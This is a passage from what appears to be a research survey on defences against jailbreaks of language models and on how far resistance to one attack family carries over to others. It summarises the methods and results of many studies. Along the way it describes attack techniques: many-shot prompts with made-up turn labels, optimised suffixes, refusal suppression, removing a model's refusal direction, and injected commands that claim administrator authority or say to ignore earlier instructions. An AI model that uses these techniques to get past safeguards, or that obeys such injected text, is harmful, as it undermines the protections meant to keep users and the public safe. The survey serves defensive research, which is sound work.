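Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They combined fine-tuning with input cleaning, in which the company hosting the model removes the real user and assistant markers from any text a person submits, so an attacker has to mark the turns of the invented conversation with made-up labels.

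Cleaning had looked unpromising in the earlier work. Anil and colleagues found that changing the labels moved the intercept but had little effect on the exponent, and seemed to make the attack more effective. Even when they used "banana" and "orange" as labels, the model's internal representations of those words came to resemble those of the real markers within a few exchanges.

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Some were attacks with 8 to 49 harmful answers or 8 to 65 insults, each ending with an appropriate reply. Half of the attacks used the genuine markers and half used made-up labels. The rest of the conversations were ordinary ones and some number-sequence puzzles, which the researchers included to preserve in-context learning.

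The table gives the share of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate under the longest attacks with genuine markers. It also gives the slope of the NLL line when cleaning forces the attacker to use made-up labels. A negative slope means extra examples help the attacker.

| Test set | Inappropriate answers, before | Inappropriate answers, after fine-tuning | Slope, cleaning only | Slope, cleaning and fine-tuning |
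|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | 44% | 2% | −0.022 | −0.013 |
| Harmful questions, second source | 29% | 1% | −0.003 | 0.003 |
| Harmful questions, third source | 21% | 4% | −0.007 | 0.001 |
| Insults | 96% | 0% | −0.013 | 0.005 |

With the combination, extra examples no longer helped the attacker or slightly weakened the attack on three of the four sets. On the first set, they still helped, though less than before. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the fine-tuned model would start to fail on that set at around 256 examples. They attribute the difference from the earlier study to the made-up labels in their training data, and report that without those labels the resistance did not extend beyond the training set.

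The 2024 experiment trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested on up to 48, which is within the lengths they used in training. Their results show that fine-tuning can flatten the curve over the range it covers, but not whether the curve stays flat beyond that range. They acknowledge that it may not, and suggest that training on longer attacks might solve the problem.

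The fine-tuning appears to do little harm to ordinary in-context learning. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original at inferring from examples that it should label digits as odd or even, but this is only one task, and it is fairly similar to the number puzzles in the training data. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, did not change significantly, and the model refused fewer harmless requests. Its replies in long, harmless conversations got worse by one measure. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared pairs of replies from a set of real chatbot conversations, it preferred the original model's 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%. Ackerman and Panickssery did not test prefills, optimised suffixes or role-play, so their results do not show whether the resistance carries over to other families of attack.

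### Defences applied when the prompt arrives

Some later defences don't retrain the model. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal to the end of every prompt. On harmful requests from HarmBench, this cut the many-shot success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.5% to 4.2%. The rate stayed about that low with up to 256 examples in the attack, the number at which Ackerman and Panickssery expected their fine-tuned version of the same model to begin failing. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%.

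The position of the added text matters a lot. The attack succeeded 58.0% of the time when a refusal example came at the start of the prompt and 42.5% when the same example came in the middle. Anil and colleagues had found a similar effect in 205-example attacks on Claude 2.0. Twenty refusals at the start reduced the success rate only from 61% to 54%, while warnings at both the start and the end reduced it to 2%. Anyone who runs the weights can leave these defences out, just as they can leave out a ban on prefills.

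Letting a model reason for longer before it answers may also help. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that on mathematics tasks, the success rate of a many-shot attack of any fixed size tended towards zero as the model used more computation. In some cases, though, a little extra reasoning made the attack more successful at first.

Chen and colleagues also provide some indirect evidence about carry-over by comparing their defence with MTSA and MUSE, two methods that fine-tune a model for safety in multi-turn conversations. Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, succeeded 77.0% of the time on the original Llama model, 34.5% after MTSA training and 31.0% after MUSE training. Many-shot success fell from 63.5% to 28.0% with MTSA and 25.0% with MUSE. If Crescendo counts as the trained attack and many-shot prompting as the held-out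 one, the carry-over ratio is about 1 for both methods.

Many-shot prompts are also long conversations, so they may not have been entirely new to these models. Some of the fall also seems to come from the models becoming more cautious in general. After MUSE training, the model refused 28.0% of the harmless XSTest questions, about three times as many as before, and both methods lowered its scores on mathematics and general knowledge. Still, the models resisted many-shot prompts about as well as they resisted gradual escalation, which is more carry-over than Anil and colleagues' results suggest.

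## Training on one attack family compared with training on many

Recovery training and many-shot training each target one attack family, but a developer can also train against several at once. The added benefit depends on how much the resistance learned from one family already carries over to the others, and on whether the model learns anything new from the extra families.

### Training only on optimised suffixes

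In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared 18 attack methods across 33 models and defences. They also trained a model against only one family of attacks, optimised suffixes, using a method they called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2).

GCG takes about 20 minutes to find one suffix for a model with seven billion parameters, which is too slow to repeat from scratch at every training step. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests with partly optimised suffixes. At each step it draws eight requests, improves each one's suffix with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and then updates the model. Every 50 steps it restarts the suffixes for a fifth of the pool to keep them varied. Unlike a fixed list of past attacks, these suffixes keep adapting to the model as it trains.

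The training minimises the sum of three terms:

−log(1 − P(t | x)) − log P(r | x) + chat loss

Here x is a request with its suffix, t is the compliant text the suffix is meant to elicit, and r is a fixed refusal. The first term penalizes a high probability of compliance. It is about 2.3 when P(t | x) is 0.9 and about 0.1 when P(t | x) is 0.1. The second term rewards the refusal. The chat loss is computed on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

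Mazeika and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral 7B and compared it with Zephyr 7B, a chat model that other developers built from the same base. The table gives attack success rates on the benchmark's test requests, and carry-over ratios calculated with GCG as the trained attack. AutoPrompt is another gradient-based search for tokens, and AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm.

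| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 | Relative fall | Carry-over ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (trained) | 69.4% | 6.3% | 0.91 | – |
| AutoPrompt | 59.7% | 5.0% | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.5% | 13.7% | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Plain request, no attack | 67.8% | 15.0% | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| AutoDAN | 75.6% | 17.2% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 32.4% | 24.8% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| PAIR | 59.1% | 47.8% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
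| TAP | 67.8% | 61.9% | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Every attack became less successful, so the training protected against more than the attack it used. But it gave almost no protection against PAIR and TAP, the two automated rewriting attacks. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several different kinds of attack.

The high ratios for human-written jailbreaks and AutoDAN overstate how much R2D2 improved resistance to those attacks specifically. Before training, Zephyr answered 67.8% of plain harmful requests, and human-written jailbreaks did no better. Much of R2D2's effect was to make the model refuse harmful requests in general, which explains a good part of the fall in every row. The plain-request rate after training is therefore a better baseline. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded at about that rate after training, while TAP succeeded four times as often.

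GCG succeeded 31.9% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat, which had gone through its developer's ordinary safety training and not R2D2. That was five times its success rate against the R2D2 model, but PAIR succeeded against Llama 2 only 9.4% of the time and TAP 9.1%. Training hard on one attack family produced the best resistance to that family but much worse resistance to rewritten requests than broader safety training did.

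The resistance also depended on the kind of request. Some requests in HarmBench come with a passage of context, such as a description of a person the model is asked to mislead. The R2D2 model answered 1.3% of harmful requests without context and 50.6% of those with it. GCG's success rate rose from 0.0% to 23.5% in the same comparison. A test that varies only the attack and keeps the requests similar to the training data would not reveal this difference.

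Length seems to be less of a problem for suffixes than for many-shot prompts. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues found in theory and in experiments that training on suffixes of one length protects against suffixes that are quadratically longer. On that scaling, doubling the training length would quadruple the length covered. This is resistance within a single attack family, so it is not direct evidence about resistance to PAIR or TAP.

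### Perturbing the model's input numbers instead of its text

The cost of GCG led Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, to train against something no user could type. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Text attacks can only swap one token for another, so they have to search through a huge number of discrete combinations. A continuous attack adds a small amount directly to the embeddings, and the gradient shows at once in which direction to push:

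δ ← δ + α × sign(∇ log P(ŷ | x + δ))

Here δ is the change to the embeddings, ŷ is a harmful answer and α is the step size. Limiting the size of δ keeps each embedding near its original value. Ten steps are enough for one training example, and the whole training run needs at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

Xhonneux and colleagues used these perturbations in two ways. Continuous adversarial training, which they call CAT, makes a fixed refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under the perturbation, and mixes in ordinary conversations. Their other method, CAPO, does without the ordinary conversations. It defines

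h = log [P(y | x + δ) / P₀(y | x)] − log [P(ŷ | x + δ) / P₀(ŷ | x)]

where y is the refusal and P₀ is the original model, which sees the request without the perturbation. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With β at 0.25, the target for h is 2, which means that the odds of refusing rather than complying should be about 7.4 times what they were originally. A model that overshoots the target also pays a penalty, and this discourages it from drifting into refusing everything.

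This training includes no text attacks, so every attack in the test is from a held-out family. The table shows success rates on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request is worth 2.5 percentage points. The "64 examples" column is for a many-shot attack with 64 compliant answers in the prompt. The last column shows how many of 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", the model answered.

| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | 64 examples | Harmless requests answered |
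|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 85% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 0% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 100% |
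| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 42.5% |

Resistance to continuous perturbations carried over well to suffix attacks and AutoDAN. The perturbations seem to be responsible, because CAPO without them cut GCG's success rate against Gemma by only 2.5 points. PAIR was again harder to resist. CAT made no difference to its success rate on Phi-3-mini and little on Mistral. CAPO did much better, cutting PAIR's success rate to 7.5% on Mistral, but that model then answered only 64% of the harmless requests.

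The fall in the many-shot column is surprising given Anil and colleagues' results. Xhonneux and colleagues tested only one length, so more examples might have made the attack work again. They also judged these answers by hand, because some were so far from normal text that the automatic classifier was unreliable. A model whose output has broken down in this way counts as resistant even though it has not learned to refuse.

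Chatting with the trained models also showed that the R2D2 model had partly learned to refuse commands, because the harmful requests in the training data tend to be commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". It refused to tell a story when ordered to, but told one when asked politely. When Xhonneux and colleagues rephrased the HarmBench requests politely, the model complied with 12.5% of them, although suffixes no longer worked on it at all. This is a clear example of a model learning an accidental feature of its training data.

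They also checked whether the training had only made the gradients useless to an attacker, the problem Tramèr and Boneh found in image classifiers. When they removed the limit on the size of the perturbation, the search succeeded against all the models they tested it on. This suggests that the resistance to smaller perturbations was real. It is little evidence about whether the disposition survived, because an attacker who can change the embeddings freely can force almost any output.

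*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation of why the method works on text. It derives a bound on the errors that altered prompts can cause in a linear transformer, a simplified model, and the bound shrinks as the perturbations in training get larger. Real models are much more complicated, so the result is best read as showing that such carry-over is possible in principle. A later method, MixAT, adds some text attacks to the continuous ones and uses a similar amount of compute, which is a small step towards the mixture that Mazeika and colleagues recommended.

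### One family compared with three

If several attack families are needed, a model trained on three should resist unseen attacks better than a model trained on one. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using a defence that does not change the model's weights. The defence adjusts attention heads, the units that let a model combine information from different parts of the text. It selects a fifth of the heads and, only while the model reads the prompt, multiplies each one's output by a number between 0.2 and 5 that depends on what the head is processing. The defence learns roughly ten thousand parameters, in models that have billions.

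Obidov and colleagues fitted the defence to 15 harmful prompts and 15 harmless ones. The harmful prompts were plain requests in one version, human-written jailbreaks in another and requests with GCG suffixes in a third. A fourth, mixed version used five of each. They then tested each version on five models with nine types of attack, using 235 prompts per type. On average, the models rejected 96.44% of attacks with the version fitted to plain requests, 98.32% with the jailbreak version, 97.18% with the suffix version and 96.58% with the mixed version. Without any defence, they rejected about 71%.

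These are the average rejection rates for four of the attack types:

| Test attack | No defence | Fitted on plain requests | Fitted on human-written jailbreaks | Fitted on suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 90.4% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| Human-written jailbreak | 57.2% | 94.4% | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| GCG suffix | 69.5% | 95.6% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| PAIR | 48.9% | 93.8% | 98.5% | 92.3% |

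Fitting on plain requests gives a carry-over ratio of about 0.94 for both human-written jailbreaks and PAIR. The mixed version scored slightly lower, but it had only five examples from each family, so the lower score does not mean that variety hurts. With 60 harmful examples instead of 15, the same mixture reached 99.05%.

The success of plain requests suggests that these models could already refuse the disguised versions, but did so too weakly. They rejected 90.4% of plain requests before any fitting, and Obidov and colleagues took the target refusals from the models' own behaviour. Fifteen examples are too few to teach a model much about jailbreaks, but they may be enough to identify the heads that affect refusal and strengthen or weaken them. Zephyr started without this advantage because it rarely refused anything. If all nine attacks work by weakening the same refusal response, strengthening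 it once should help against all of them, though confirming that would require measurements inside the model.

The result could also mean that the models had become more likely to refuse in general, which is a real risk with so little data. After ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed set of 30 examples, the models rejected 96.14% of attacks but gave a helpful response to only 24.64% of ordinary requests. AttentionSwitch mostly avoided this. When it was fitted on plain requests, the models still helped with 98.52% of ordinary requests, and they wrongly refused 10.32% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, up from about 8.6%.

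The nine attacks are less varied than they may seem. The mixed version was tested on six attack types absent from its fitting data, but five of them (PEZ, UAT, AutoPrompt, GBDA and a variant of GCG) also use gradients to search for a string of tokens. Only PAIR works in a clearly different way. The test did not include prefills or many-shot prompts. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, prefills still worked fairly often after models were trained to refuse plain questions, so training on plain requests may be enough only against attacks that go through the user's message.

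Some of the attacks may also have been weak. GCG succeeded against an undefended Vicuna 13B only 28.1% of the time here, while Mazeika and colleagues recorded 65.6% for Vicuna 13B. The two studies used different requests and judges, which could explain part of the gap. Their results for OpenChat 3.5 were close, at 64.7% and 65.3%.

Obidov and colleagues also ran a stronger test, in which the attacks could adapt to the defence. They ran GCG directly against the defended models and let PAIR rewrite its prompts after seeing the models' answers. Average rejection fell to 85.23% for the version of the defence fitted on plain requests. PAIR succeeded 18.5% of the time, about three times as often as its earlier prompts had, and GCG succeeded 11.1% of the time, up from 4.4%. Using the adaptive figure for PAIR lowers the carry-over ratio from 0.94 to about 0.69.

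For some models the loss was even larger than the average. PAIR originally got past Llama-3.1-8B 28.5% of the time. The defence appeared to cut this to 1.7%, but the rate rose to 21.7% once PAIR could adapt. Most of the apparent protection on that model was resistance to particular prompts. On Vicuna, by contrast, adaptive PAIR succeeded only 7.7% of the time, down from 52.8% without the defence, so a good deal of the carry-over there was real.

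### Which attacks are useful for defence

If a developer has room for only a few attack families in the training data, the obvious choice is whichever attacks succeed most often. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this works. It defines v(S) as the safety, on a scale from 0 to 1, of a system after its developer has built a defence from a set of attacks S. The developer can choose the defence and the safety test.

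The usefulness of an attack depends on which others are already in the set. Two role-play attacks may teach the same lesson, so the second adds little, while two weak attacks may complement each other. To divide the credit, Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. For attack i among n attacks, it is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

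The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is the improvement from adding i to S. The Shapley value is therefore the average improvement from adding an attack to the defence when the attacks are added in random order.

Suppose that a system with no defence scores 0. Training on attack A alone raises the score to 0.6, training on attack B alone raises it to 0.5, and training on both raises it to 0.7. A adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. B adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes after A, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values add up to the total improvement of 0.7.

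The exact calculation for ten attacks requires measuring 1,024 sets of attacks, and adversarial training requires training a new model for each set. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure some of the sets and fit a predictor to estimate the rest, and they call the resulting score AttackSHAP. On Qwen2.5-7B, with adversarial training as the defence, predictions from about 150 measured sets correlated at 0.91 with the measured values for other sets.

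Their comparison of success with usefulness is simpler and does not use the Shapley value. For each of ten attack categories, they measured the success rate against an undefended Llama-3-8B, and then the safety score with a defence built from that category alone. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.215. The three categories they single out were these:

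| Attack category | Success rate without defence | Rank by success | Safety score as sole defence data | Rank by usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 62.0% | 1 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Refusal suppression | 27.0% | 2 | 0.904 | 1 |
| Role-play | 0.0% | 9 | 0.890 | 2 |

Refusal suppression, which means telling the model not to refuse or apologise, did well on both attack success and usefulness for training. Role-play never succeeded against the undefended model but was still the second most useful category. Suffixes were the most successful attack but ranked seventh in usefulness. Adversarial training usually uses only successful attacks, so it would have left out role-play.

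Zhou and colleagues got this ranking by placing defensive examples in the prompt, not by training the model's weights. An example of a role-play request followed by a refusal can remind the model to refuse disguised requests, much as Chen and colleagues' single refusal example did with many-shot attacks. A gibberish suffix followed by a refusal may be a poorer reminder. Training the weights could produce a different ranking, because repeated updates can teach the model to resist suffixes in ways that a few examples in the prompt cannot.

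The ranks also exaggerate the differences. First and seventh place are only 0.058 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so training on almost any of the categories produced a good defence. With just ten categories, the correlation is very uncertain, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.7. The study gives good reason to doubt that success rates are a reliable guide, but it doesn't establish that role-play is generally better training material than suffixes.

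In another experiment, they tested whether using more attack families works better. They used Ministral-3-8B, again with examples in the prompt, and calculated a score that combined resistance to attacks with a smaller penalty for refusing harmless requests. The system scored 0.196 with no defence. Random pairs of attack categories averaged 0.618, but random groups of four averaged 0.534. The best pair their search found scored 0.854, and the best group of four scored 0.940. A group made up of the four most successful attacks scored 0.861.

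Adding families therefore helped in this case only when they were well chosen rather than picked at random. Each random average comes from only five sets, so the drop from two families to four may be due to chance. The chosen sets' scores are probably a little high, because the greedy version of the search picked attacks using the same safety score that the study reports. Even so, the choice of families seems to matter more than their number, at least for defences that work through the prompt.

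### Training on combinations of known techniques

A developer could also break attacks into smaller parts and train on those. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that new jailbreaks mostly recombine techniques from older ones. A jailbreak might, for example, combine a fictional setting, a claim of authority and a request for a particular format. The study calls each technique a skill.

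The researchers extracted 16,901 skills from 32 papers on attacks, then merged them into a dictionary of about 397. They set a cutoff of 15 August 2024, so that older attacks supplied the skills and later ones served as unseen attacks. The dictionary is sparse, meaning it should describe any one attack with only a few entries. In their analysis, the more of the older skills the dictionary covered, the better it explained later attacks.

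Their training method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), applies this to defence by building training prompts from varied combinations of skills rather than simply replaying known attacks. The 397 skills can form about 79,000 pairs and more than ten million groups of three, so no developer could train on all of them. The researchers hope that a model trained on a varied sample will recognise the skills in combinations it has not seen. They report better resistance to later attacks, including multi-turn ones, with few extra refusals of harmless requests. They attribute the gain to covering more skills, and found that adding more attacks without new skills mattered less.

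This would explain some of the uneven results from training on a single attack family. R2D2 was trained on strings of tokens. Resisting those shares no obvious skill with resisting a persuasive story, and R2D2's resistance barely extended to PAP or PAIR. PAIR and TAP have much in common, which fits Cao and colleagues' finding that resistance carried over between them.

The claim that new attacks recombine old skills is hard to test. A dictionary with hundreds of entries and millions of combinations can describe many texts fairly well, including texts unrelated to jailbreaks. A convincing test would compare how well it describes later attacks with how well it describes harmless prompts of similar length. Even with the cutoff, later attacks are not independent of earlier ones. Researchers read one another's papers and often build on published methods, so recombination in the literature is unsurprising.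 Somebody with a different background, or an automated search that optimises strings of tokens, might find attacks that the dictionary covers poorly.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it may help the defender less than it seems to, because an attacker may need only a new combination or wording of old skills. The polite requests that got past R2D2 involved no new technique. PAIR used the same procedure in both of Obidov and colleagues' tests, but it succeeded three times as often when it had access to the defended model's answers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues argue more generally that a defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may still fail against an attacker who studies it and keeps adjusting.

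Developers can let the training attacks adapt too. R2D2 did this for suffixes by having GCG keep updating a pool of them against the current model, and the trained model resisted suffixes better than other attacks. Running PAIR or TAP the same way would add natural-language attacks to training, but would require many more queries to the model at every step. Auditors can also adapt their attacks. If a model has learned to resist a known list of probes, an auditor is more likely to get through by rewriting each probe in light of the model's last answer than by working through the list.

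## Whether different attacks work through the same mechanism inside the model

R2D2 made a model resist optimised suffixes but did little against PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language. The two attacks may get past refusal in different ways inside the model, in which case each needs its own defence. If they instead rely on the same internal change, training the model to withstand that change should help against every attack that depends on it. Several groups have looked for a shared mechanism in models' activations, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

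### Blocking one jailbreak with a vector from another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on four chat models. For each type that worked well, they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the average change that the jailbreak makes to the model's activations:

v = average of [a(request with jailbreak) − a(plain request)]

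Here a is the activation in a middle layer at the last token of the instruction. They then subtracted one jailbreak type's vector from the activations while the model answered requests of every type. The test set had 20 requests per type, and the jailbreak had worked on all of them, so the success rate started at 100%. As a control, they also subtracted a random vector of the same length.

The table gives the average success rate across all types after subtracting some of the vectors. Each average includes the vector's own type, which is only one of about thirteen.

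| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Refusal suppression | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| Evil character | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 10.7% |
| Wikipedia article | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Random | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

The suffix result is the most surprising, because the suffixes were gibberish and differed from request to request, yet the vector averaged from them also blocked role-play and fiction attacks. The random vector stopped some attacks too, but partly by breaking the answers, whereas with the jailbreak vectors the models mostly gave ordinary refusals.

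Ball and colleagues also compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. These scores are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they seem, because every vector starts from the same plain requests. Suppose the plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak sat at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The two jailbreaks would be as far from each other as from the plain requests, but their vectors would still meet at 60 degrees, giving a cosine similarity of 0.5.

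The subtraction experiment has a related weakness. Subtracting any jailbreak vector pushes the activations back towards those of a plain harmful request, which the model usually refuses. The results show that one push can block many jailbreaks, but those jailbreaks might still get past refusal in different ways.

Different jailbreaks may all work by making a request look less harmful to the model. To test this, Ball and colleagues built another vector, a harmfulness vector, from the difference between harmful and harmless questions. Effective jailbreaks reduced this harmfulness signal in most of the models, but the size of the reduction was not clearly related to how well a jailbreak worked.

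### Training a model to refuse without its refusal feature

Arditi and colleagues had found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that removing one direction from a model's activations stops it from refusing. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, argue that most attacks succeed by suppressing this direction, which they call the refusal feature. They calculate it at each layer, at the last token of the user's message:

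r = average a(harmful requests) − average a(harmless requests)

To remove the feature from an activation, they compute

a′ = a − (r̂ · a) r̂ + m r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one and m is the average value of r̂ · a for harmless requests. The second term erases whatever the activation has along the refusal direction, and the third puts back the amount that a harmless request would have.

GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks all shifted the activations of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B roughly opposite to the refusal feature. Some of that similarity would be expected anyway, because both directions are measured from the same starting point, plain harmful requests. In a second test, the researchers took attacks that had worked and reset the refusal feature to its average value for the original requests. Success rates fell sharply, while scores on general knowledge and conversation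 barely changed. Restoring the feature is evidently enough to bring back refusal, but it might be enough even if an attack had also worked by other means.

Their training method, ReFAT, builds on this. It trains the model on 5,000 harmful requests, which the model learns to refuse, and 5,000 harmless conversations. Half the time, chosen at random, training removes the refusal feature from the later three quarters of the layers, so the model has to recognise harmful requests without its most obvious signal of harm. ReFAT recalculates the feature every four steps because training changes it. The method takes about 1,700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2. The training data contains no jailbreaks, so all four attacks were new to the model.

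The table compares ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same data and with CAT, a method from Xhonneux and colleagues that trains on perturbed embeddings. The last column gives the success rate when the attacker removes the refusal feature directly. All figures are averages over three automated judges.

| Model and training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | Feature removed |
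|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals | 4.9% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 7.4% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, ReFAT | 7.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.1% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B, refusals | 13.5% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 70.0% |
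| Mistral 7B, CAT | 9.7% | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 10.1% | 67.2% |
| Mistral 7B, ReFAT | 5.8% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 28.7% | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 7B, refusals | 5.1% | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 9.9% | 44.2% |
| Gemma 7B, CAT | 4.4% | 14.9% | 14.8% | 9.1% | 9.4% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 7B, ReFAT | 5.2% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 18.8% |

Ordinary refusal training is the right baseline because it shows how much of the improvement comes from practising refusals. Compared with this baseline, ReFAT cut the success of both GCG and PAIR by about half or more on every model. If feature removal counts as the trained attack, the carry-over ratio for PAIR is 0.76 on Llama, 0.71 on Mistral and 1.22 on Gemma. R2D2's ratio for PAIR was only 0.21, but it was measured on a different model and without this baseline. ReFAT did no better than ordinary refusal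 training against human-written jailbreaks on Gemma, however.

The gains don't seem to come from refusing everything. The ReFAT models answered about as many harmless XSTest questions as the models with ordinary refusal training, though both were trained on some XSTest examples. When Yu and colleagues removed the feature from the trained Llama, the model often began in a friendly, compliant tone and then refused, much like a model trained to recover from prefills.

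Some suffixes still worked against the trained Llama, including ones that made it respond in Italian or slang. The requests used to calculate the refusal feature were quite different from these responses in language and style, so Yu and colleagues suggest using a more varied set. The remaining failures could come from how they estimated the feature, or they could mean that one direction doesn't cover every way of getting past refusal.

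### Predicting whether an unseen attack will work

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, concluded that different attacks exploit different features. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five models and recorded which attempts succeeded. Then they trained activation probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input and have nothing to do with the probes that auditors use. The simplest kind calculates

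P(attack succeeds) = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the activation at the last token of the prompt, w and b are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Other versions used small neural networks, which can pick up patterns that a weighted sum can't.

When the same attack methods appeared in training and testing, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least about 70% accurate on the other two. Guessing would give 50%. Kirch and colleagues also trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each attack. Mean accuracy was typically below 70% and often below the guessing baseline. Only the probes on Ministral 8B, which had no safety fine-tuning, did consistently better on unseen attacks.

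A probe could fail this test even if all ten attacks shared a mechanism. Suppose one attack succeeds 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. A probe could then be right 90% of the time just by identifying the attack, without detecting what makes either one work. The attacks should be easy to tell apart, because Ball and colleagues found that activations form separate clusters by jailbreak type. The probe would probably classify a new attack according to whichever familiar attack it resembles, and could easily do worse than chance. Balancing successes and failures across the whole dataset doesn't prevent this unless they are also balanced within each attack.

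The probes for some models also had few successful attacks to train on. The best attack on Llama 3.2 3B worked 14% of the time, or on about 42 of the 300 requests. The best attack on Ministral worked more than 90% of the time, which may partly explain why its probes did better. Kirch and colleagues say that universal features could exist that their probes cannot detect.

They also used the probes to change the models' behaviour, by pushing activations towards those the probes associated with failed attacks. This reduced harmful answers, and it worked better with small neural networks than with linear probes. However, the test used 100 plain harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether a push learned from some jailbreaks would block others, as Ball and colleagues' vectors did.

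Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, got perfect transfer between attack types, but on an easier problem. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in material the model has to process, such as a web page. For each attention head, they measured

ρ = attention to instructions ÷ (attention to instructions + attention to data)

The instructions come from the developer, and the data may contain the injected command. One probe used these ratios to detect whether a command was present, and another to predict whether the model would obey it.

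On Qwen3-8B, a detection probe trained on any one of six types of injection perfectly separated attacked inputs from clean ones for all six types. The AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random attacked input higher than a random clean one, was 1.000 for every pair of training and test types in each of four combinations of task and prompt template.

But the six types are very similar. Each adds an order to the data telling the model to reply with an exact phrase, followed by the same closing words forbidding any other output. They differ only in the lead-in, which may use line breaks, tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, pretend that the task is finished, claim an administrator's authority, combine several of these tricks or be left out entirely. In jailbreak research these would count as variations within one family. The clean inputs were reviews, news stories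 and other passages without an added order, so a probe only needed to detect a command in the data. A harder test would include harmless documents that naturally contain commands, such as recipes.

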